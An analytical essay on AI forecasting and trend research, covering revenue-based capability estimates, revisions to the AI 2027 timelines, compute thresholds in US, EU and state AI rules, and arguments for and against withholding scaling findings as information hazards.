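In 2026 the AI Futures Project also began using revenue as an input to its forecasts, with revenue rising about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, each point would multiply revenue by 10^(1/15), or about 1.17.

A forecaster can reverse this relationship to estimate capability from sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about 14.7-fold in the year to autumn 2026, which corresponds to a gain of 15 × log10(14.7), or 17.5 points. Revenue has some advantages over a benchmark, because customers choose the tasks and there is no maximum score.

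Investors would find the conversion valuable because it translates a rise in the index into revenue. If Anthropic's models gained 15 points over the next year, its annualized revenue would rise from $81 billion to $810 billion. The company's $1.5 trillion value at its listing would then be less than twice its annual sales, which would make the shares look very cheap.

Buying them for that reason would be risky. Capability and revenue rose together over a few years in which developers also added computing capacity and customers learned to use the products, so the conversion can't show how much revenue came from capability alone. It also applies only to a company that stays near the frontier, since the price of any fixed capability falls quickly. The rate can't last either, because another 15 points would bring Anthropic $8.1 trillion a year, and 15 more would bring $81 trillion, most of the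 world's output.

### Grades and revisions

When AI 2027 was published, its authors already thought that AI would probably take somewhat longer than in their story. In December 2025, a new version of their model forecast the automated coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay largely to limits on power, data centers and chips, which the new version modeled in detail.

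The AI 2027 team graded its own scenario in February 2026 and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted, Observer reports. At that pace, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen around spring 2029.

On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

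The AI Futures Project revised its forecast again. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his median date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. If METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", and the group called for an industry-wide pause. thezvi agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

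Lifland's median moved by three years, longer than it takes to build a large data center. A company that had planned construction around his earlier date would have had no time to adjust. Anyone using these forecasts to time an investment needs a plan that still works if the date moves again.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can do. He finds that the time horizon for OpenAI's own work, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implied. His evidence is closer to real work than a benchmark is, but it covers only a few months and includes little from Anthropic, the company METR studied. Naam and METR could both be right if models are improving faster on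 well-defined tests than on messy real work.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. The company said the material was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic set its share price less than two weeks after the report came out, so buyers could read that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed, but they couldn't check much of the evidence.

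## Compute thresholds and the value of trend research to governments

Anthropic could redact METR's report because nobody outside the company had a right to the evidence. A government can create such a right, but it first has to decide which developers to ask. Several governments have used a compute threshold for this, which places extra duties on any developer that trains a model with more than a set number of operations. These thresholds are the most visible public use of trend research, so they are the main benefit to weigh against any investment the research encouraged.

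### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other things a developer needs: data, algorithms and skilled people. A large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips and many megawatts of power. Whoever owns the chips can refuse to let others use them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The operations used in a training run are also easy to count.

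Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC made most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center chips. A government that wants to trace large purchases of compute therefore needs to deal with only a few companies.

Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to test, because they have to book chips in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run starts that the model will pass a threshold.

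These points matter only because more compute tends to produce more capable models. Sastry and colleagues support that claim with trend research, including OpenAI's 2018 analysis, the 2020 scaling laws and the 2022 recount, which Heim co-wrote. Trend research therefore has a well-documented influence on the idea of regulating by compute, but its influence on the particular numbers in the rules is much harder to establish.

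### Where the numbers came from

| Rule | Compute test | Other tests | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | separate reporting for large computing clusters | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | over 10^25 FLOP | the European Commission can also designate models below the line | in force |
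| California's SB 53 (2025) | over 10^26 operations | heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | over 10^26 operations | the same $500 million revenue line | takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order required companies to tell the government when they were training such a model, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. It was aimed at future models, since no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when President Biden signed it. The EU chose a threshold that already covered a few models, including GPT-4. Their developers must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce any "systemic risk", report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

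Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification for either threshold in the policies themselves. Erben and colleagues, who include Sevilla of Epoch AI, wrote that the EU's threshold was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission cites Epoch AI for the cost of training a model at the threshold, which it puts at tens of millions of euros. This shows that officials used Epoch AI's data to explain the threshold, but not that they used it to choose the threshold.

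California seems to have inherited its figure from Biden's order through an earlier state bill. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported in 2024 that the bill relied on the same threshold as the order. The governor vetoed the bill, but SB 53 kept the number a year later. No known record links a particular trend study to any of the three American rules, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars and AI laboratories had supported setting a threshold.

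The revenue tests need no trend research, because a company's revenue is in its accounts. They also spare universities and startups that pass the compute threshold as chips get cheaper. New York's legislature first sorted developers by their spending on compute, then switched to revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion without selling anything, so in California it would escape the heavier duties however large a model it trained.

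Little evidence supports the occasional claim that the same research led to chip export controls. Sastry and colleagues describe the October 2022 US restrictions on selling AI chips to China without tracing them to any study of compute trends. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed controls on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as part of its AI Diffusion Framework, reusing the executive order's threshold. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework.

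The best-documented influence came after the EU had set its threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies by outside experts it had hired, to inform how officials apply the Act. In one of them, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission hadn't taken this advice by September 2026, when a survey of thresholds still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

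### How quickly a threshold ages

Suppose the largest model has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, and a government sets its threshold five times higher, at 10^26. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the first model reaches the threshold after one year. Call every model within a factor of ten of the largest a generation. The threshold covers the whole generation once the largest model reaches 10^27 FLOP, which is 50 times the starting point:

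ln 50 / ln 5 ≈ 2.4 years.

This takes 2.8 years with fourfold growth and 2.2 years with sixfold growth. A rule meant for one or two exceptional models therefore applies to every serious competitor within about three years, before many legislatures would have amended it.

Models passed the executive order's compute threshold at roughly this pace. Nine months after Biden signed the order, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold. By 18 months after the signing, two public models had exceeded it, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

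Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's database to forecast how many models the thresholds would cover. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. Past data showed that models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take about 90% of training compute. They divided the total accordingly and drew random models until they had used it up. These are their median forecasts for the end of each year, with 90% intervals:

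| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The totals are cumulative, so they overstate how many new models a regulator would see each year. The median forecast is that 48 new models would pass the EU's threshold in 2028. The forecast could also be less reliable than it looks. In Kumar and Manning's test, every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell inside their 90% intervals, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

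Still, a regulator needs this kind of information to decide how many people to hire. In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU's threshold would cover more companies than the EU expected (Clark, 2024). By April 2025, about 30 public models had exceeded the threshold.

One solution is to tie the threshold to the training compute of the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that compute would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The drawback is that a developer's duties would then depend on what its rivals had trained, possibly in secret.

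It isn't clear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in two years. Over that time, the threshold would have to fall tenfold to keep covering the same capability, but rise about 25-fold to keep covering the same number of leading models. Trend research can supply both figures, but legislators have to decide whether they are worried about a particular level of ability or about the newest models.

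### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Hooker's main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any fixed threshold will soon be wrong. Better data and training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. She lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. She also argues that researchers have been bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can know where to set a threshold. Problems such as toxic text and leaked personal data already occur in models far below either threshold.

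Sara Hooker's comparison of Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B makes compute look like a worse measure of capability than it is, because legal thresholds count operations, not parameters. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which supports her point, but much less dramatically than the 22-fold difference in size. Both models are also under the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which isn't meant to rank the models below it.

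Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They defend it only as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They argue that evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards developers need. They compare this to the EU's rules for online platforms, where having 45 million monthly users triggers a risk assessment. User counts don't measure harm either, but officials can use them to decide which platforms to examine first.

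Under the executive order, a developer whose model passed the 10^26 threshold would have had to report it but could have carried on. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. ABC News quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, for example, asking what happens if 10^26 is "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" Under the EU's rules, a developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

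The defense of compute thresholds as a first filter is much weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because regulators don't then examine them more closely. The think tank CERRE (2025) questions whether a model needs high training compute to be risky. The EU partly addresses this problem by allowing the Commission to designate smaller models. California defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a small but dangerous model falls outside its law. How much this matters depends on how often such models appear. Heim and Koessler think better training methods are unlikely to let a small model overtake one with orders of magnitude more compute, because developers of large models can use the same methods.

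Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. This would probably track risk better, but developers would find it harder to tell in advance whether the rules applied to them. Lawyers at Cravath (2026) argue that criteria must be clear, because a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. An index with a published formula might satisfy them if developers could calculate a model's score before paying to train it.

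The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Both want regular updates and measures besides compute. They mainly disagree about whether a crude number is better than nothing while governments develop something more precise. It probably is for a duty to notify officials, since a false alarm only creates some paperwork. A rule that forbade training above a threshold would need much better evidence that compute tracks risk.

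### Inference and post-training in 2026

Since 2024, developers have shifted more of their effort to stages that compute thresholds measure poorly. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU's threshold and the former American one do not count inference, the running of a finished model. Inference can use a lot of compute if the model reasons at length or produces many answers and picks the best. A developer could therefore train a model below the threshold and make up some of the lost capability by using more compute when the model runs. This soon gets expensive for a product with millions of customers, but much less so for someone who wants a few dangerous answers.

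Regulators who set compute thresholds must also decide whether to count training done after pretraining. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised leaving it out, partly because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. A year later, Erben and colleagues, again including Heim, cited an estimate that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on this later training. They advised regulators to include all computation that directly changes a released model's parameters, and admitted that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. Since experts are revising the definition this quickly, a statute that fixed it for a decade would probably be out of date for most of that time.

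Regulators also have few ways to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on compute figures from the developers themselves, with no independent technical check. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers calculate compute in two ways, from their chips and from the model's design, so that officials can compare the results. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This could catch developers that under-report, but it would also flag honest developers with better training methods.

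More efficient training and heavier use of inference have therefore weakened thresholds without making them useless. Ansari, who wants governments to regulate inference as well, still considers them a useful first screen. Companies still train the most capable models with enormous amounts of compute, so governments can use a threshold to identify those companies. A threshold is much less reliable for ensuring that every model below it is safe.

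### Public data or confidential reports?

A government can apply a threshold without Epoch AI's database. It needs the true compute figure for each model, which the developer has and outsiders can only estimate. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three even in its "confident" estimates, and an error that large could easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Sastry and colleagues call public information about compute "coarse-grained" and insufficient on its own. The executive order therefore had companies report directly to the government, and developers also notify the Commission directly.

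Public data was more useful before these rules existed. Before the executive order, according to Sastry and colleagues, only the companies knew the details of their largest training runs, and the US government typically learned about a new model when the public did. Someone choosing a threshold in 2023 could still see from public estimates that at least one known model had reached 10^25 but none had reached 10^26. The US government could perhaps have demanded these details in confidence a few years earlier, since the order relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. Most other governments had no such power over American companies and would have had no data without public estimates.

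Public data also lets people outside government challenge the regulator. Hooker used Epoch AI's figures to show that the EU's threshold would at first affect only a handful of models, and Kumar and Manning used them to warn that it would later affect far more. If only officials and developers had the data, the regulated companies would be almost the only ones able to argue that a threshold was set at the wrong level. This is a strong reason to publish some data, though not necessarily an estimate for every model.

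A government could collect exact figures in confidence and publish only the number of models above each threshold. Those counts would be enough to debate the rule and would reveal less about individual companies. However, anyone who compared the counts for 10^25 and 10^26 over a few years could work out roughly how fast training runs were growing.

Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of confidential reports would be a prime target for spies, and that officials who moved to a competing company could take valuable knowledge with them. There is little reason to steal Epoch AI's estimates, because they are freely available and approximate.

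Investors could also learn from these publications. To count future models for regulators, Kumar and Manning had to forecast the AI industry's total compute use, which is close to forecasting demand for chips. They also expected a growing share of that compute to go to running models and to experiments, which would interest investors choosing between suppliers. To show where a regulator could act, Sastry and colleagues identified the few companies that dominate the supply of AI chips, and investors can use the same passage to find companies with little competition.

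It is doubtful that this was worth much to investors. Chipmakers report their sales every quarter, large technology companies announce their planned capital expenditure, and the market shares of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia were well known before anyone proposed regulating AI through those companies. A regulator's confidential files would be far more valuable to a trader, because they would show which developer was about to begin an unusually large training run. If governments replaced public estimates with confidential reports, they would also need rules to stop people who read those reports from trading on them.

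## Arguments for keeping scaling and timeline findings quiet

Researchers who find a trend usually have to make their own rules about who may see it, whereas an official who reads a developer's confidential report works under existing ones. Since 2018, a few AI organizations have published their rules, and others have simply left numbers out of a paper.

### Data and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, and lists about thirty types. In a data hazard, the risk comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an attention hazard, it comes from pointing out something potent, even if the details are already public, because someone looking for a way to do harm would otherwise have too many possibilities to search.

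If faster AI development is harmful, a scaling law can be a data hazard, because a developer can use its exponents to plan a training run and get a better model for the same money. OpenAI's 2018 compute chart was almost purely an attention hazard. Most of its data came from published papers, and engineers couldn't use it to build anything, but it could show a rich company how little money it might take to outspend the whole field.

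Leaving out the numbers reduces a data hazard, but it does little to keep the idea from attracting attention and can attract more. Bostrom notes that someone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it's valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a subject gives its rivals a hint that the subject is valuable.

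### Who has withheld what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of making AI safe, adopted the most sweeping policy. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that the institute would keep most results internal unless staff decided to release them, because he couldn't tell in advance which ideas would help people build more powerful AI. An idea might be like interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that doesn't make computers faster, or like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though it isn't enough on its own to recognize a cat in a photograph.

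Much of Soares's case was about productivity. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and found that they thought more freely in closed meetings. He also expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit people, get outside feedback, and raise money from donors who couldn't see the work. Someone else might also discover the same things in the meantime.

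Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's decision to keep research private would at least produce data on the consequences. Outsiders have learned little from it because they can't judge whether the unpublished results were dangerous. MIRI later shifted toward policy and public outreach, which depend on sharing information. One reader welcomed the change in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

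OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The clause was still there in June 2026. OpenAI published its compute chart in 2018 and its scaling laws in 2020, so it evidently didn't think either was too dangerous to share. Altman (2026) doesn't mention publishing research in *Our principles*. He calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", though releasing a model is a different decision from publishing a finding about one.

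Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) has more detailed rules. The AI safety startup labeled each project secret, private or public. Only named people could know about a secret project, and only chosen groups could know about a private one. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. The company calculated that if each of 30 employees had a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 would do so was only 21%.

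Conjecture's examples of hazardous information include code that trains networks faster, which is a data hazard. Another example is the company's own interest in a published technique for faster training, an attention hazard that it wanted to keep from outsiders. But the policy covered only information that directly advances AI capabilities, and its examples don't include forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

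### Safety or competition?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no model size, training compute, hardware or details of the training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding them. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable.

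In the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI announced that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but its chart of the results showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Investors could learn that progress was predictable, while rivals couldn't see how much compute GPT-4 had taken. This makes sense for a company protecting its lead, but one mainly worried about drawing money into AI would have been more careful with the announcement.

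Bostrom calls a company's risk of losing valuable knowledge to a competitor an intellectual property hazard. A company can worry about both this and safety when deciding whether to publish a finding, so its stated reasons don't settle which matters more. It helps to look at who does get the information. Anthropic, for example, was cautious about publishing but not about telling its investors, who pay for faster progress.

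The missing numbers led to some wild guesses. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the published curve to estimate that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 140 times Epoch AI's later estimate. Assuming a design that uses only part of the network for each token lowered the estimate to about 1.1 trillion parameters. A competitor that believed the larger figure might have given up or tried to raise far more money than it needed.

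### The case for silence and the replies

The argument for withholding a finding needs three premises:

- the finding isn't obvious, so rivals wouldn't soon reach it by themselves;
- rivals, or people who might fund them, would act on it;
- those who need it for safety or regulation can get it privately.

This argument also assumes that earlier investment in AI does harm. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano disputes much of the argument. He had helped start ARC Evals, which later became METR, and was urging it to publish more of what it learned about AI agents. He was writing about test results and agent design, but most of his reasoning also applies to trends.

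Researchers often make the same discovery independently. Baidu published findings on predictable scaling before OpenAI did. According to Christiano, within two months of GPT-3's release several people had separately found that a language model could be prompted to reason step by step. In the discussion under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, one commenter proposed starting with what people would have tried anyway, since publishing something that others would do within weeks changes little. The commenter added that this is harder to apply when laboratories react to each other, because each might build a dangerous system only because it expects the others to.

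Even if others discover a scaling result independently, publishing it can still draw attention to it. Baidu's finding was public for more than two years before GPT-3, and no company had built a language model that large because of it. A second paper reporting a known result adds hardly any data, but it can still be the one that investors notice.

Christiano accepts that sharing better information about AI may increase investment, but he estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. His main reason is that developers underestimate their own systems and take too few precautions. He also thinks that more enthusiasm would do little to speed up the people pushing hardest for progress, who are already short of chips and trained staff, whereas governments respond strongly to clear evidence.

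He also argues that published results mostly inform people outside the field, because those who work with the models already have a good sense of what they can do. This is less reassuring about investors than about engineers, because investors such as pension funds are outsiders as much as parliaments are.

Christiano also doubts that speeding up AI is always harmful. Work on AI agents might bring progress forward by one day but use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made later, slowing later progress by half a day. He guesses that a day of preparation is worth twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. If later progress didn't slow at all, society would lose a day, and if it slowed by 0.9 days, society would gain the equivalent of 0.8 days now. He considers any slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

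This part of Christiano's argument fits trend research badly. He thinks improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware also speed up later progress, so the amount that comes back is well below zero. Much of the investment that a compute trend might encourage goes into such improvements. Buying existing chips sooner may leave fewer to buy next year, but a new chip factory keeps adding to the supply.

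The premise about private access is the weakest of the three. Ministers can read confidential briefings, but a government that wants to restrict AI needs the support of voters, who can't. People are also right to be suspicious of a costly policy whose reasons are secret. Employees and favored investors who know the finding can trade on it, and confidential reporting to regulators carries the same risk.

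Secrecy between developers can also be dangerous. Some game theorists model AI development as a race in which each side can skimp on safety to go faster. When luck largely decides the winner, the race can be safer if competitors know each other's strength. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when extra investment almost guarantees victory. The model is simplified, but it suggests that rivals don't always behave more carefully when they know less.

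Publication also lets other people find mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size misled developers for two years even though anyone could check it, and the error might have lasted longer if only OpenAI had seen it. Long afterward, researchers were still working out why the advice differed from DeepMind's. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) lists two papers on the discrepancy, one of them by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song. But DeepMind's correction also showed every developer how to get a better model from the same chips, which is a drawback for anyone worried about acceleration.

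### A formula, a dataset and a date

The case for secrecy is strongest for scaling formulas, because engineers can use them directly. Legislators need to know that more compute produces better models, but they have little use for an exponent of 0.050. A laboratory can share a formula with its own safety researchers and a few outsiders without publishing it. In 2020, however, secrecy would have achieved little unless OpenAI had also kept GPT-3 quiet, because competitors could copy the product.

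The case for silence mostly fails for a compute dataset like Epoch AI's. Much of the data comes from public sources, so a bank's analysts could build their own version. Leading laboratories already know how much compute they use. Governments without the power to demand reports can't get the figures privately, and outside researchers need them to challenge a badly chosen threshold. Publishing the dataset without a trend line wouldn't reduce the attention hazard much, because readers could easily add one.

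Some parts of a dataset might be worth publishing late. A supplier or trader can use a satellite estimate of the power at one unfinished data center this month, while a regulator studying the industry can usually wait. Delaying publication by a few months would keep most of the public value and reduce the commercial value, although traders can buy satellite pictures themselves.

A timeline estimate contains almost nothing that helps a developer build a model. It affects investment by attracting attention, which it also needs to work as a warning. A forecaster who tells the public that AI may automate research within three years can't keep investors from hearing it too.

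This worry has become more pressing as forecasts reach larger audiences. When Anthropic's founders described how forecasting had motivated their scaling work, some forum readers saw it as perhaps the most dramatic case of a forecast changing the outcome it predicted. They suspected that safety researchers' benchmarks were having a similar effect. The 2025 dispute over Mechanize gave such critics another example.

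People also disagree about how much AI companies should reveal about their most advanced internal systems, which is information forecasters want. Critics of disclosure argue that rivals would learn from internal test results which research directions work, and that companies would use the results to raise enormous sums. Anthropic gave the risk of helping competitors as a reason for redacting METR's report. A law requiring the same disclosure from every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage to each, since they would all learn about each other, but it wouldn't prevent the results from attracting more money to the industry as a whole.

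Forecasters can choose what to emphasize. AI 2027 gave dates and described what might go wrong. Aschenbrenner also gave dates, but he told readers that the market was underpricing the boom as well. Forecasters can leave out such advice without weakening their warnings. Doing so probably reduces a forecast's effect on investment only slightly, because investors who believe the dates can work out for themselves which companies would benefit.

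Keeping forecast dates secret would be worse than publishing them. If the AI Futures Project had kept AI 2027 private, nobody outside the group could have graded it or noticed when Lifland's estimate moved by three years. The group could still have sold its forecasts to hedge funds, which would have encouraged investment without warning anyone else. Forecasts should therefore normally be published with their uncertainty and reasoning. If a forecast relies on an unpublished technique, however, the author could give the date and withhold the technique.

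### When one researcher can decide for everyone

Even a good policy on withholding findings fails if someone else publishes them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this can happen among people who all want to do good. If several of them can each publish a finding, the one who is most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them. The problem is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

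Suppose publishing a finding has a true value of −1, so it does some harm. Each researcher's estimate has a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the value is positive, and an 84% chance of correctly keeping quiet. The chance that all N researchers keep quiet is therefore 0.84^N, which shrinks quickly:

| Researchers who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
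|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

To counter this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each person is less willing to act alone. The group could vote, or each member could publish only if she thinks a majority would approve. Even without communicating, each can set a higher bar for publishing. In their model, each of four researchers should publish only if she estimates the finding's value at more than about 1. This cuts the chance of publishing the harmful finding from 50% to 9%, while a finding with a true value of +1 is still published 94% of the time.

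The same problem can also produce too much silence. Conjecture's policy required every member of a private project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to agree before the company could make the project public, so the most pessimistic member could block publication. If publishing is worth +1 and a project has five members who each make errors of the same size, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly objects.

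Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle fits history poorly, since people who defied their peers often brought about progress. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards originality so much that scientists no longer need extra encouragement to break with their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the historical admission against them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects more narrowly that people who understand the problem will already allow for it. They could do so by setting a higher bar for acting, as in the original model, but few researchers know how many others are weighing the same decision.

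The numbers in the table probably exaggerate the problem for AI forecasts. Forecasters read each other's work and use the same METR and Epoch AI charts, so their errors are correlated. If they all made exactly the same error, twenty of them would be no more likely to publish by mistake than one. The tenth published forecast of AGI by 2030 also adds much less than the first. But the principle of conformity applies only to people trying to serve the common good, and a fund manager who publishes a forecast to attract clients has no reason to follow it.

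Christiano believed in 2023 that most AI safety researchers supported sharing information about capabilities, and wrote that he would become more skeptical of sharing if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it. It is hard to decide which community counts. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone the decision affects. For AI timelines, that would include people who could learn of the forecast only if someone published it.

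## Measuring whether the research changed investment

The case for withholding a finding depends on how much publishing it would change investment. Evidence of such an effect can come from documents, comparisons between companies, or market prices. The closest quantitative studies measure how investors respond to AI news in general, and none estimates how much investment safety-motivated research caused.

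### Documents and testimony

A dated internal document is most convincing if someone wrote it before the decision and used the finding to choose an amount or a date. OpenAI's emails from 2017 come fairly close, since they connect the growth of compute with the need for outside capital. But people can also write memos to justify purchases they already wanted. Successive budget drafts are better evidence because they can show that a number changed soon after the finding arrived, though the change may have had another cause, such as a competitor's product release that week.

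Internal documents often become public through lawsuits. They therefore overrepresent companies that someone has sued, and the passages that one side found useful.

People involved in an investment decision can explain reasons that nobody wrote down, but they may misremember them or have a stake in the answer. An executive whose investment succeeded may prefer to credit her own judgment rather than a chart she saw online. Interviewers could reduce these problems by asking what changed her mind before they mention any research, and by questioning her colleagues separately.

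### Filings and earnings calls

Listed companies explain their spending to shareholders every quarter, so researchers can count how often they mention an idea. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts references to superintelligence in the earnings calls of large technology companies. It found none at Amazon or Google for the third quarter of 2026, when the two companies spent a combined $130 billion on capex. Researchers could count mentions of "scaling laws" in the same way.

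Such a count would mostly show what executives expect to persuade shareholders. Amazon defended its spending by predicting that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Its planners may have based that number on scaling laws or on what customers said they wanted to buy.

### Companies with the same information

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could all read the same public research, but their spending grew at very different rates. In the third quarter of 2026, capex rose 118% from a year earlier at Amazon, 114% at Google and 80% at Meta. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies implies growth of about 30% at Microsoft, which was waiting for outside suppliers to deliver capacity. Public research can explain these differences only if some companies took it more seriously than others.

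The research could still have raised spending at all four companies, and comparing them would not reveal this. A useful comparison needs some companies that learned of a finding and some that didn't. Suppose two similar companies each spend $10 billion. One hears about a finding and spends $14 billion the next year, while the other doesn't and spends $13 billion. The estimated effect is $1 billion, assuming their spending would otherwise have grown equally.

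Comparing the budgets of a company that knew about a finding and one that did not assumes that the finding had no effect on the second company. That assumption is doubtful in AI because competitors react to each other. If the second company increased its budget only because the first one did, the finding caused part of both increases, and the comparison underestimates its effect. It is also hard to draw conclusions from the slow response of OpenAI's rivals to its 2020 scaling laws, because OpenAI differed from them in much more than what it knew.

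### Interest rates and AI timelines

Market prices react faster than budgets. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to measure what investors believe about AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. But real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly wrong.

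*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of the post, starts from a standard formula:

r = ρ + g/σ

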